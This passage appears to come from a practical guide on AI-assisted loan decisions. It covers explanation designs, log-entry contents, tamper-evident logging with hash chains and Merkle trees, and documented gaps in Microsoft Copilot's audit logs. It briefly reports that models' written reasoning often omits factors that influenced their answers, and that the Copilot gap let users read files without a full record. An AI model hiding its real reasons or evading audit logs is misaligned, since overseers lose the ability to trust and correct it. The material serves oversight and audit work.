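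Their own table doesn't fit that conclusion well. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation, so by this measure every kind of explanation helped. Palod and colleagues suggest that people with limited knowledge cannot judge a bare answer, but if so, the explanations were informative. The share of wrong answers accepted supports their conclusion better, since the one-sided argument raised it from 54.2% to 58.0%. But both the summary and the two-sided version led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point drop with two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance.

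Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time, although a different model had written it afterward. They rated the full reasoning, which DeepSeek R1 had produced while working out its answer, helpful 56.5% of the time. A lender therefore should not choose a format by asking officers which one best helps them understand how the AI reached its answer.

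The results may not carry over to people who can check the advice. Participants who said they already knew the solution were most accurate with the answer alone (80.0%) and least accurate with two-sided arguments (61.5%). This subgroup was probably small, because Palod and colleagues had recruited people who lacked the expertise to solve such problems. But a loan officer who can divide €1,840 by €4,000 resembles this subgroup more than the other participants.

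### Evidence for each claim

A display can also match every claim with its evidence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display on 26 NASA researchers and engineers. Each participant edited two 300-word drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars missions, and could question the model while editing. For one draft, participants could click a sentence in the model's answers to see the source passage. For the other, the PaperTrail interface split the answers and the papers into claims. It marked claims in the answers that the papers did not support and listed relevant claims from the papers that the answers had left out.

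PaperTrail reduced average trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants kept about as much of the model's text. Reliance, where 1 means that someone changed nothing, was 0.73 with the ordinary display and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Participants had about 20 minutes per draft, far more time than a loan officer has. Even so, more than half mentioned time pressure, and one reported depending on the AI more because of it. The system was slow, and participants rated PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary display. On a small laptop, one participant could read "only a line or two at a time".

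However, the result doesn't prove that participants missed errors. The reliance score counts changed words, so someone who corrected the one false figure in a draft would still score close to 1. The ordinary display also showed exact passages, so the study compared two detailed displays, not a detailed display with a plain answer.

Simple, blunt labels had a larger effect in *Trust Me on This*, a study by Łajewska and Balog (2026). Twenty-one crowd workers compared pairs of answers in which one answer had better evidence. They judged the better-supported answer more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Some explanations listed supporting passages, some linked each statement to its source, and some named topics that the answer had missed. Workers switched from the worse-supported answer to the better-supported one in 27 of 100 comparisons with the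 linked statements, 23 with the lists and 19 with the missing topics.

All these explanations were truthful, and some stated that the weaker answer had "no traceable origin", so participants only needed to believe the label. An assistant that has misread a bank statement will not reliably label its own mistake, so a lender would have to base such labels on separate checks. Participants sometimes preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical, and several dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion.

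### How often people open the sources

People seem to check AI answers less than they claim. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and only 39 said they never verified the answers. But participants in the experiment with random citations checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, even though hovering over a citation counted as checking. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

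Other studies found similar behavior. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that users checked references most often on ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Users were satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used records of real browsing and found that people very rarely clicked the sources cited in Google's AI-written summaries.

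Opening a source seems to help. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long over each question as the others, so the difference may simply be that more careful people were more likely to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but nearly two thirds of the people who opened them still got the answer wrong.

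Users can also question the assistant directly. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of AI answers and user replies from real conversations. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. In the most skeptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of such answers. The records do not include clicks, so some users who did not question an answer may have checked it elsewhere.

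The answers gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the method for detecting appeals to authority was often wrong and the saved conversations were missing some sources. A loan explanation that begins "According to the lender's policy" can sound well sourced but give the officer nothing to check.

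### Confidence scores and warnings

An officer might use a confidence score to decide which recommendations to check. Warren and colleagues tested whether this works by showing 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave the drug's usual starting dose as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the screenshot had a confidence label or percentage, source icons, or no indicator.

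People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, showing high rather than low confidence raised the rating by 0.15, about as much as the answer being right. The indicators had small effects on trust, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment used screenshots in which people could not open the sources, so it tested the appearance of source icons, not whether sources help people check answers.

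Eight people interviewed by Warren and colleagues also disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. A lender should leave such scores out unless it can explain them and has tested that they match the assistant's accuracy.

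General warnings are easy to add but do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three kinds of task. A warning such as "This assistant sometimes counts loans that have just ended" is therefore more promising than "AI can make mistakes".

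### The loan officer's screen

Since few people open sources, the screen should display the relevant words without a click. For the case with the car payment, it could look like this:

> **The €420 car payment needs checking first** because the bank statements describe it as the final instalment (line 11). Without it, debt payments are €1,420, or 35.5% of income, which is below the cap.
>
> **The recommendation is to refuse** because debt payments are €1,840, or 46% of income, and the cap is 43%.
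>
> **Policy, version 12, clause 4.2:** "Monthly debt payments may not exceed 43% of monthly income."
>
> **Bank statements, February 2026:** salary €4,000 (line 3); mortgage €1,150 (line 8); car loan, final instalment, €420 (line 11); credit card €270 (line 15).

The screen shows the contrary evidence first because a hurried officer may stop reading at "refuse". Because this evidence is a fact from the file with a line number, the officer can check it faster than a general argument for approval. The lender should not require an objection every time, since officers would learn to skip the box if it were often filled with weak ones. If the search finds no contrary evidence, the screen can list the documents searched.

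Marks on unsupported claims should be few, since the lender already holds back any recommendation that could depend on an unsupported claim. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

None of the experiments above involved loan officers, so the evidence for each choice is indirect:

| Choice | Evidence |
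|---|---|
| Give links to sources | Tested. They reduced agreement with wrong answers when the sources were real and mostly accurate (Kim and colleagues) |
| Show the exact passage beside the claim | Partly tested. Interviewees preferred excerpts, and an earlier fact-checking study found that built-in evidence increased engagement with sources (Warren and colleagues); the effect on decisions is unclear |
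| Mark unsupported claims | Tested, with mixed results. Truthful labels changed which answer people trusted (Łajewska and Balog), but a detailed display did not change how much text people kept (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) |
| Give the strongest contrary evidence | Tested only as arguments about exam problems, with a promising but uncertain result (Palod and colleagues) |
| Warn about specific known failures | Tested on other tasks, where it helped people catch errors (Blanchard and colleagues) |
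| Make the officer think before accepting the advice | Tested on other tasks. It may reduce overreliance but takes effort (Biswas and Lin) |
| Put contrary evidence above the recommendation | Plausible, not tested |
| Label sources "check against" instead of "based on" | Plausible, not tested. It avoids implying that the assistant used the source |

The lender could make the officer think first by hiding the recommendation until the officer has entered a provisional decision. Doing this for every file would be slow, so the lender might do it only for applicants close to the cap.

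The lender can test screen designs on its own officers with copies of old files. It plants errors in some of the recommendations, then counts how often officers accept the right ones and the wrong ones with each design. It needs both counts, because officers who rejected everything would catch every error. To detect a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong recommendations that officers accept, the lender would need nearly 400 wrong recommendations per design, or about 20 each for 20 officers.

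### The applicant's explanation

A refused applicant needs to find out whether the lender's decision rests on a mistake and how to challenge it. The applicant isn't choosing whether to rely on the assistant, because the lender has already decided. None of these studies tested explanations on people in that position.

One result from the Theta experiment is a warning, though. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, but only 27.6% did if they saw one. A persuasive refusal letter might similarly discourage an applicant from questioning a mistake. The lender still has to give its reasons, but it can present the facts behind them as things to check:

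> We refused your application because your monthly debt payments are 46% of your monthly income, and our limit for this loan is 43%. We used your bank statements for February 2026, which show a salary of €4,000 and payments of €1,150 for a mortgage, €420 for a car loan and €270 for a credit card. If any of these amounts is wrong, or you have paid off any of these debts, please tell us and a loan officer will review the decision.

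This wording is plausible but untested. It omits the clause and line numbers, which the applicant can request.

If the letter is wrong, linking to the correct policy may not protect the lender. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

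In this case, the lender shouldn't send the letter until the officer has asked the applicant about the car loan.

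## Decide what each log entry must contain

The lender should store the explanation that the loan officer saw, because a refused applicant may ask for the reasons months after the decision. The lender could instead keep only the inputs and have the assistant write the explanation again on request. This would reduce the amount of sensitive text it holds, but the new explanation may differ from the original.

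### Why a regenerated explanation may differ

The model may have changed since the decision. Most lenders use a model on another company's servers, and Ojewale and colleagues point out that providers may keep patching or retraining a model long after a customer starts using it. A provider may also retire the old version, and then nobody can run it again.

Even an unchanged model can produce a different text. It chooses each token partly at random, so the probability of repeating a whole explanation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

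p(text) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If an explanation has 200 tokens and each has a 99% chance of recurring when the model is rerun, the model will repeat the explanation word for word only about 13% of the time. Most differences will be harmless rewording, but some will change the reasons or even the recommendation. Turning off random sampling helps, though small rounding differences on the provider's servers can still change a token.

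The sources change too. If the lender raises its cap to 48% in June, an assistant that searches the policy in August will find the new cap and recommend approving an applicant whom the lender refused in March. The lender could archive the old policy, but it would also have to archive the bank statements, the calculation and the assistant's instructions. After that, storing the explanation as well takes almost no extra space. At 50 kilobytes of text per case, 100,000 applications a year would take up 5 gigabytes.

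The request may also differ from the original one. An investigator who asks "Why did you refuse this application?" tells the model the outcome. The model has no memory of the first run, so it will write reasons that fit a refusal, regardless of what led to the recommendation in March.

Rerunning the assistant on stored inputs is still a useful test, for example to find out whether a different postcode changes the recommendation. The lender should log each rerun as a new entry with its own date and never present it as the original explanation.

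### The log entry for the loan case

Organizations have no agreed list of log fields to copy. According to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), each system architect independently derives the fields from the regulation. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. It also checks that the log identifies the system version. The list does not include explanations, unless they count as part of the output.

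Suppose the loan officer has a long queue and refuses the application after 41 seconds, without asking about the car payment that the bank statements describe as the final instalment. The lender's log entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Entry 88213, application 40517 | Which case is this? |
| Times | Recommendation at 2026-03-03T14:02:11+01:00, on screen at 14:02:19, decision at 14:03:00 | What happened first, and how long did the officer take? |
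| Model version | Version 7, as reported by the provider with the answer | Had the lender tested this version? |
| Settings | Randomness 0; limit of 600 tokens; reasoning summary on | Could a setting explain a strange or incomplete answer? |
| Prompt template | Template 14, with the complete input | What instructions did the model receive? |
| Retrieved passages | Policy version 12, clauses 4.2 and 4.5; February bank statements; application form; a fingerprint of each | Did the model have the right rule and the right facts? |
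| Calculation | 1,840 ÷ 4,000 = 0.46; 0.46 > 0.43 | Was the arithmetic right? |
| Recommendation | Refuse | What did the assistant advise? |
| Explanation as generated | Full text from the model | Did the lender's software remove or change anything? |
| Explanation as displayed | Full text of the screen, with citations and the car payment warning | What did the officer have in view? |
| Support checks | All claims supported; contrary evidence in line 11 of the statements | Did the lender's own checks find a problem before the decision? |
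| Faithfulness tests | Cap test of 17 February: followed the changed cap in 58 of 60 runs. Postcode test: 400 of 1,000 applicants done | What did the lender know about the assistant's citations and reasons? |
| Officer's actions | Officer 226 opened no documents, changed nothing, refused the loan and wrote "over cap" | Did a person really make the decision? |
| Approval | Approval A-31, waiver W-7 | Who allowed this configuration, and for which loans? |

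Each log entry should record the model version that the provider reports with the answer, because the general model name that the lender's software requests may point to a newer model after an update.

Each log entry should include everything in the model's input, whether or not the explanation cites it. Past cases can influence a recommendation without being cited, and an investigator couldn't see that influence in a log of only the cited passages. A *fingerprint* is a short code computed from a text, which changes if the text changes. An investigator can use it to confirm that an archived copy of the policy is the right one, but can't reconstruct the policy from it, so the lender has to keep the copy too.

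The log needs both the model's original explanation and the version the officer reads, because the lender's software edits the text in between. The software inserts exact quotations, adds the warning about contrary evidence and may delete a sentence that has no source. If it deleted a remark about the applicant's postcode, only the original version would still contain that remark. The letter to the applicant needs its own entry, since its wording differs from the explanation on the officer's screen.

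The lender should record the support checker's verdict on each claim and the checker's version, because checkers make mistakes and an auditor may want to repeat the checks with a better one. The lender runs faithfulness tests when it changes the model or the prompt, not for every application, so each entry refers to the most recent test of the same configuration. A good result describes how the assistant usually behaves, not how it produced this particular explanation.

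The entry shows that the warning was on the screen for 41 seconds, but the officer may not have read it. Opening no documents doesn't prove the officer was careless, since the screen already showed the relevant lines.

The entry should identify the individual officer. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing a language model's inputs and outputs. Its developers could then trace errors that customers reported, but the logs identified only the client organization, not the person who reviewed the result. Fixing this would have meant changing the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that links each automated decision to the reviewer's identity, verdict and comments. A security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) requires the approver's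 identity and the outcome for security-critical actions that an AI system initiates. A staff number is enough for the lender's log if a separate list links it to a name.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The AI Act has no explicit rule on whether to keep this text. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, the word "reasoning" does not appear in the Act's documentation and record-keeping provisions for high-risk systems.

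The text is better evidence when it mentions an improper factor than when it doesn't. If the model wrote "this postcode has many defaults", the lender knows that it linked the postcode to defaults and has a strong reason to test whether the postcode affected the recommendation. If the text never mentions the postcode, the lender learns little, because the hint experiments found that models often leave out things that influenced their answers. The text doesn't prove what caused the recommendation in either case, so the lender has to test that by changing the input and checking whether the recommendation changes.

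If the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, the log should label it as a summary. Otherwise, an investigator might conclude that the model's reasoning didn't include the postcode, when the summary had left it out.

It seems better for a lender to keep whatever reasoning the provider returns, give fewer people access to it than to the rest of the entry, and not present it to the applicant as the reason for the refusal. The reasoning is sometimes the only trace of an improper factor, and an American lender that deleted it might also break the rule on keeping information used in evaluating an application. A lender might still prefer to delete everything except the explanation, because the reasoning may contain guesses about the applicant's health or family that the officer never saw, and an applicant who requests a copy of their personal data may be entitled to those guesses too.

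### Recording approvals and changes to the system

The approval field refers to a separate record because the lender approves a configuration once and then uses it for thousands of applications. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail for records of this sort. The trail covers five stages in the life of a system, which would apply to the loan assistant as follows:

| Stage | What the trail records | Loan assistant |
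|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the training data, filtering, training settings, tests before release | The provider's records, which the lender may never see |
| Choice of a base model | Name, version, licence restrictions, intended and excluded uses, responsible owner | The credit department chooses version 7 for personal loans |
| Adaptation and testing | Data for further training, or versions of the prompts, search index and safety rules; test results and known limits | Template 14, the policy index and the cap test of 17 February |
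| Deployment | What went live, where and when; settings; who can change it or restore an earlier version | The assistant goes live in two branches on 23 February |
| Operation | Monitoring, complaints, incidents, fixes and updates | An officer reports that the assistant counts loans that have just ended |

Software can record most of these events, but people make the approvals, often in meetings or emails that are hard to find later. Ojewale and colleagues therefore give human decisions the same status in the trail as technical events. An *approval* authorizes something, such as using a dataset or putting a model into service. A *risk waiver* permits an exception to the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. In an *attestation*, someone vouches for a statement, such as that the tests are complete. Each one records the person responsible, the reason, what the decision applies to, any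 conditions and the supporting documents.

In the loan case, approval A-31 might allow the assistant to advise on personal loans if an officer reviews every refusal. Waiver W-7 might allow it to go live before the postcode test is complete, provided the lender finishes the test by 31 March. If an applicant later complains about discrimination, the lender can use the waiver to find out who accepted that risk and why, because the entry for the individual application does not include this information.

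The system has three layers. In the *capture* layer, small pieces of software called emitters produce an event when, for example, the prompt changes or someone discovers an incident. People enter their approvals, with the required details, through a separate tool. The *store* layer adds the events to a chronological trail in which later alterations are detectable. In the *use* layer, auditors check that the trail is intact, filter it by model or deployment to build a timeline, compare two versions and export the relevant part.

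All events have the same core fields, including an event number, a time, the person or program responsible, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Organizations in a particular sector can add stricter rules. A rule for high-risk systems might require the log to contain an approval before any record of a completed deployment, so that software could detect an unauthorized launch.

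Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that this is practical. It connects to a common training program with a few lines of code. They describe the effort and overhead as modest but report no measurements of processing time or storage, so their evidence is mainly that developers need to change little code. They also acknowledge that a large system could produce millions of records, which people could search only with good tools.

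For each request to a deployed model, the library records fingerprints of the input and output, the response time and an optional short preview, so by default it would not preserve an explanation. The paper advises organizations to favor such metadata over raw text to protect privacy. This is sensible for a record of system changes. However, a lender with only the fingerprint could confirm that a surviving copy of an explanation was genuine but could not recover a lost one. The design allows the trail to refer to fuller internal logs with stricter access controls, and the lender's explanation log could be one of these.

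Even a complete trail has limits as an explanation, because it records the order of events without establishing that one caused another. In the paper's example of a bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage, investigators could quickly find the model version, the prompt and the approvals. They would still have to analyze other logs and interview staff to learn why the customer received that advice.

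### Recording how people and the assistant work together

Ojewale and colleagues also describe a hospital AI assistant that drafts notes and follow-up plans after patient visits. Months after its introduction, staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results. The assistant may have left out some recommendations, or clinicians may have relied too heavily on its standard plans. Investigators therefore need to know how often clinicians accepted its drafts with few edits, which they can't learn from the model version and settings.

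*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that current logs miss many failures of this sort. They focus on system events, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. Serious failures often arise instead because people misunderstand the system's role, delegate too much to it, or do not notice and repair a misunderstanding. The paper proposes a minimum record with six elements. The lender could apply them to the loan case like this:

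| Element | Possible record in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The assistant passed the case to officer 226 at 14:02:19 |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Declared: adviser. Observed: the officer followed it in 198 of the last 200 cases |
| Oversight checkpoints | The screen asked for a check of the car payment; the officer did not respond |
| Repair episodes | None; correcting the payments to €1,420 would have been one |
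| Grounding signals (signs that both sides are working from the same understanding) | The officer did not confirm whether the car loan had ended |
| Owner of the final decision | Officer 226 |

Comparing declared and observed roles adds the most to the earlier log entry. One quick refusal proves little about the officer's role, and the assistant may simply have been right in most of those 198 cases. But if the officer also followed the assistant when its screen showed contrary evidence, the lender would struggle to argue that a person made the decisions and that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions therefore did not apply.

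The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about an airline chatbot's misleading information. These examples can show what such a record would contain, but not whether keeping it helps an organization catch more failures.

The paper also argues that logs of system events alone are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. This is debatable, since Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to risks and monitoring but does not mention transfers of authority or repairs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious and fits the text better. It accepts that a basic log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and finds a stronger basis for richer records in Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. On this view, a lender could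 comply with the letter of the logging rule and still have no evidence that its officers were able to question the assistant's advice.

Recording everything officers do would create other problems. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not legitimize the surveillance of workers. Officers who know the lender counts opened documents may also open them without reading them, just to leave a record. The lender would do better to record a few actions that require judgment, such as answering "Is the car loan still running?"

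### The two draft standards

Two unfinished standards may eventually settle some of these choices. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and is intended to support compliance with the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as supplying the technical specification and the European one as connecting it to the law. Once the EU has formally cited the final European standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

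The draft international standard *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025) makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to log. The system's documentation must justify the criteria for choosing them. Events can come from human oversight, automated monitoring for attacks or bias, or normal operation, such as a user's request and its outcome. The draft also recommends recording times in a standard format and, where feasible, listing entries in the order the events happened.

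VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical organization, lists the information that the draft requires or recommends, mostly details about errors and how the system handled them, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The list does not include explanations, but the draft's general definition of a log is broad enough to cover them because it mentions outputs, decisions and annotations. The draft also gives screenshots as an example of a log entry, so the lender could store the officer's screen as an image. It mentions redress for users as a possible purpose of logging, and a stored explanation would serve that purpose well.

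The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), ties the required level of traceability to the harm a system could cause. If the harm could be irreversible, for example, the provider must ensure that logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm and its cause. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, so a provider that identified discrimination by postcode as a risk might have to log events that help analyze it.

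The European draft's definition of traceability requires that an authority or the provider be able to verify from the logs that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition doesn't require explanations, and the draft's table of contents doesn't mention them. A record that version 7 assessed a personal loan application and returned "refuse" without an error would provide much of the evidence needed, even though it contains no reason for the refusal. Explanations may be more relevant to the companion drafts on transparency and human oversight, which Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists as Parts 2 and 3 of the same series.

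Neither logging standard was final in June 2026. Smith reported that month that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The comment period for prEN 18229-1 ended on 20 August, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. The catalogue entries list planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the AI Act's logging duties begin to apply to credit assistants.

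A lender that waits for the final texts will have little time to build and test its log, and neither standard is likely to specify every field the lender needs. According to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The lender should therefore record the log format's version number in every entry, so that it can add fields later without making older entries unreadable.

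## Keep the log complete, unaltered and private

Entry 88213 records that the loan officer refused the application in 41 seconds while a warning was on the screen. If the applicant complains, the lender has a motive to alter that entry. Anyone who can edit the database could change "opened no documents" to "opened three documents" in a few seconds, and an auditor might never notice.

### Fingerprints and chains

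The fingerprints the log keeps of the policy and the bank statements come from a *hash function*. SHA-256, a common one, turns text of any length into 32 bytes, and changing a single character gives a completely different result.

Storing each entry's fingerprint beside it would not help much, because a person who changes the entry can replace the fingerprint too. A *hash chain* makes this harder by computing each fingerprint *f* from the entry and the previous fingerprint together:

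fᵢ = H( entryᵢ, fᵢ₋₁ )

The table uses invented four-character fingerprints.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88212 | Application 40516 approved | 3c91 | 7ad0 |
| 88213 | Application 40517 refused; no documents opened | 7ad0 | e25b |
| 88214 | Application 40518 refused | e25b | 90f4 |

If someone changes entry 88213 to "three documents opened", its fingerprint changes, perhaps to 16c8. Entry 88214 still contains e25b, so the fingerprints no longer match. To hide the change, the person has to recompute entry 88214 and every entry after it.

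The Python library by Ojewale and colleagues works this way. The first entry has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a fingerprint. A verifier recomputes the whole chain and reports how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch. A chain alone can't show whether entries are missing from the end, although the paper says this check confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. If someone deletes the last 50 entries, the remaining ones still match each other, and an auditor can detect the loss only by knowing from another source what the last fingerprint should be.

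### Checkpoints held by an outside party

The lender controls the whole chain, so it can rewrite all of it. An ordinary computer can rehash a year's 5 gigabytes of entries in about a minute, and the new chain would pass every internal check. Digital signatures, which prove that the holder of a secret key approved a text, don't solve this if the lender holds the key, because it can sign the new version too.

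The lender therefore has to send checkpoints to a party it does not control, such as its external auditor. A *checkpoint* contains the latest fingerprint, the number of entries and the time, with the lender's signature. If the lender sends one every midnight and later changes entry 88213, the recomputed chain will not produce the fingerprint the auditor received on the night of 3 March. The signature prevents the lender from denying that it sent the checkpoint.

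Outside timestamping seems close to essential for a lender, because the lender runs the log and is also the party most likely to want it changed. Ojewale and colleagues treat it as an optional way to strengthen a log.

Checkpoints don't prevent changes to the log, and they reveal changes only if someone compares the log with them. They also can't reveal edits made before an entry's first checkpoint. The officer refused the loan at 14:03, so the lender had almost ten hours to edit the entry before the midnight checkpoint. Hourly checkpoints would shorten that time with almost no extra work.

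### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

A chain is awkward for proving something about a single case. To show that entry 88213 belongs to a chain of a million entries, using only the latest checkpoint, the lender would have to hand over the 911,787 entries that follow it, which contain other people's salaries and debts.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. In the definition given by the IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft from the organization that writes internet standards, each parent's value is the hash of its two children's combined values. For four entries A, B, C and D:

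AB = H( f(A), f(B) )

CD = H( f(C), f(D) )

root = H( AB, CD )

The checkpoint now contains the root. To prove that C is in the log, the lender supplies C itself, f(D) and AB. The checker computes f(C), combines it with f(D) to get CD, and then combines AB with CD. If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, C was in the log when the lender sent that checkpoint.

The proof needs two supplied fingerprints for a log of four entries, three for a log of eight, and one more each time the log doubles. Doubling a single entry 20 times gives 1,048,576, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 fingerprints. At 32 bytes each, these fingerprints take up 640 bytes, less than the loan explanation itself.

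This is an *inclusion proof*. A *consistency proof*, which is similarly short, shows that a newer version of the log extends an older one. With Monday's root, Tuesday's root and a consistency proof, the auditor can confirm that the lender only added entries, without reading any of them.

### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Certificate Transparency, the established example of this design, protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site sends a certificate in which a specialized company vouches that the site belongs to the bank. If that company issues a certificate to an impostor, the bank may never find out. Certificate Transparency addresses this by recording certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees.

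According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone can monitor these logs for wrongly issued certificates. A log's operator issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't supply the proof, that is evidence that the log isn't working correctly. An earlier IETF draft adds that people can compare the log roots they were given to catch an operator who shows them different versions of a log.

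The lender could adopt the signed timestamp by sending the applicant a receipt with the refusal letter. The receipt would contain the time and the fingerprint of the log entry. If the applicant complained in August, the lender would have to produce an entry that matched the receipt, together with an inclusion proof. The lender should also send the same roots to its auditor and its regulator, so that it cannot show them different versions of the log.

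Certificates are public, so a bank can search the certificate logs for any it never requested. Outsiders cannot search a lender's log for wrong entries in the same way, because loan files are private, but they can still check that the lender has not changed the entries.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Hashing protects only the entries the software writes. If the software fails to record a recommendation, the next entry links to the last one recorded, and the chain still passes every check. Ojewale and colleagues therefore describe a verified timeline as complete "relative to the stored log".

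This has happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read and summarize an organization's files. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system automatically logs users' interactions with Copilot once an organization has turned on auditing. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without leaving the expected record in the audit log.

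In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman explains that he was trying to generate log entries to test one of his company's products when he discovered by accident that they were unreliable. A user could also cause the gap in the log deliberately, for example to read confidential files before leaving for a competitor. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) specifies that the audit event lacked the file's name. An administrator who only counted events might therefore have found nothing missing.

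Korman reported the problem at once. By his account, Microsoft told him on 2 August that it would finish the fix on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE number, a public identifier for a security flaw, and first gave the reason that customers did not need to take any action. When he objected that this contradicted its published policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman concedes that the second reason for not issuing a CVE number fits Microsoft's policy, but he thinks it is wrong not to tell customers, because some rely on these logs to meet legal duties, such as those protecting American health data.

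The gap may have lasted a long time. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that Michael Bargury, another security researcher, described the problem at a conference in August 2024. Korman believes that any organization that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log, though he gives no count of the affected records. When Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix, the audit record listed the files that Copilot had used, but the fix does not add the missing names to older records.

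For the lender, the equivalent would be an entry for application 40517 with the recommendation, the time and an empty list of retrieved passages. A Merkle tree would preserve that entry with the list still empty.

### Checks for missing entries

The simplest check for missing entries is a *sequence number*, which the lending system should assign before it sends a request to the assistant. If the log then contains requests 51,201 and 51,203, the lender knows to look for 51,202. If the logging software instead numbers entries as it writes them, an event that it never writes leaves no gap. Failed requests need entries too, or every network error will look like a missing record.

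The lender should also check the log against the decisions recorded in a different system. If the lending system issued 8,412 decisions in March and the log contains 8,412 entries for them, the log could still lack three decisions and contain three others twice. Matching the two lists by application number would reveal both errors. The lender can also compare the log with the refusal letters it sent and the number of requests on the model provider's bill.

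Neither check would have caught the Copilot gap, because the event was logged but its contents were incomplete. To catch a gap like that, the lender can compare the passages listed in each entry with the document store's own record of what it sent to the assistant.

Software can prevent some gaps in the log by showing the recommendation only after it receives confirmation that the entry was saved. The drawback is that officers cannot use the assistant when the log is down.

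The lender can also test the log by performing actions that should be recorded and checking that the expected entries appear. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. The researchers changed agents' settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's published list of logged events. Four types of event were missing, including changes to an agent's authentication and to its logging. Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October 2025, and the researchers confirmed that all four types appeared. In November, two of them were unreliable again, and in March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Because logging can fail again after a fix, the lender should repeat its own test after every update, using a few invented credit applications.

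### Entries that were false when written

A complete and unaltered log can still be wrong, and hashing neither prevents nor detects such errors. A faulty screen program might record that it displayed the car payment warning when the warning was hidden below the edge of the officer's screen. An officer might also click "checked" without checking. The lender can reduce the first kind of error by comparing a sample of entries with stored screenshots.

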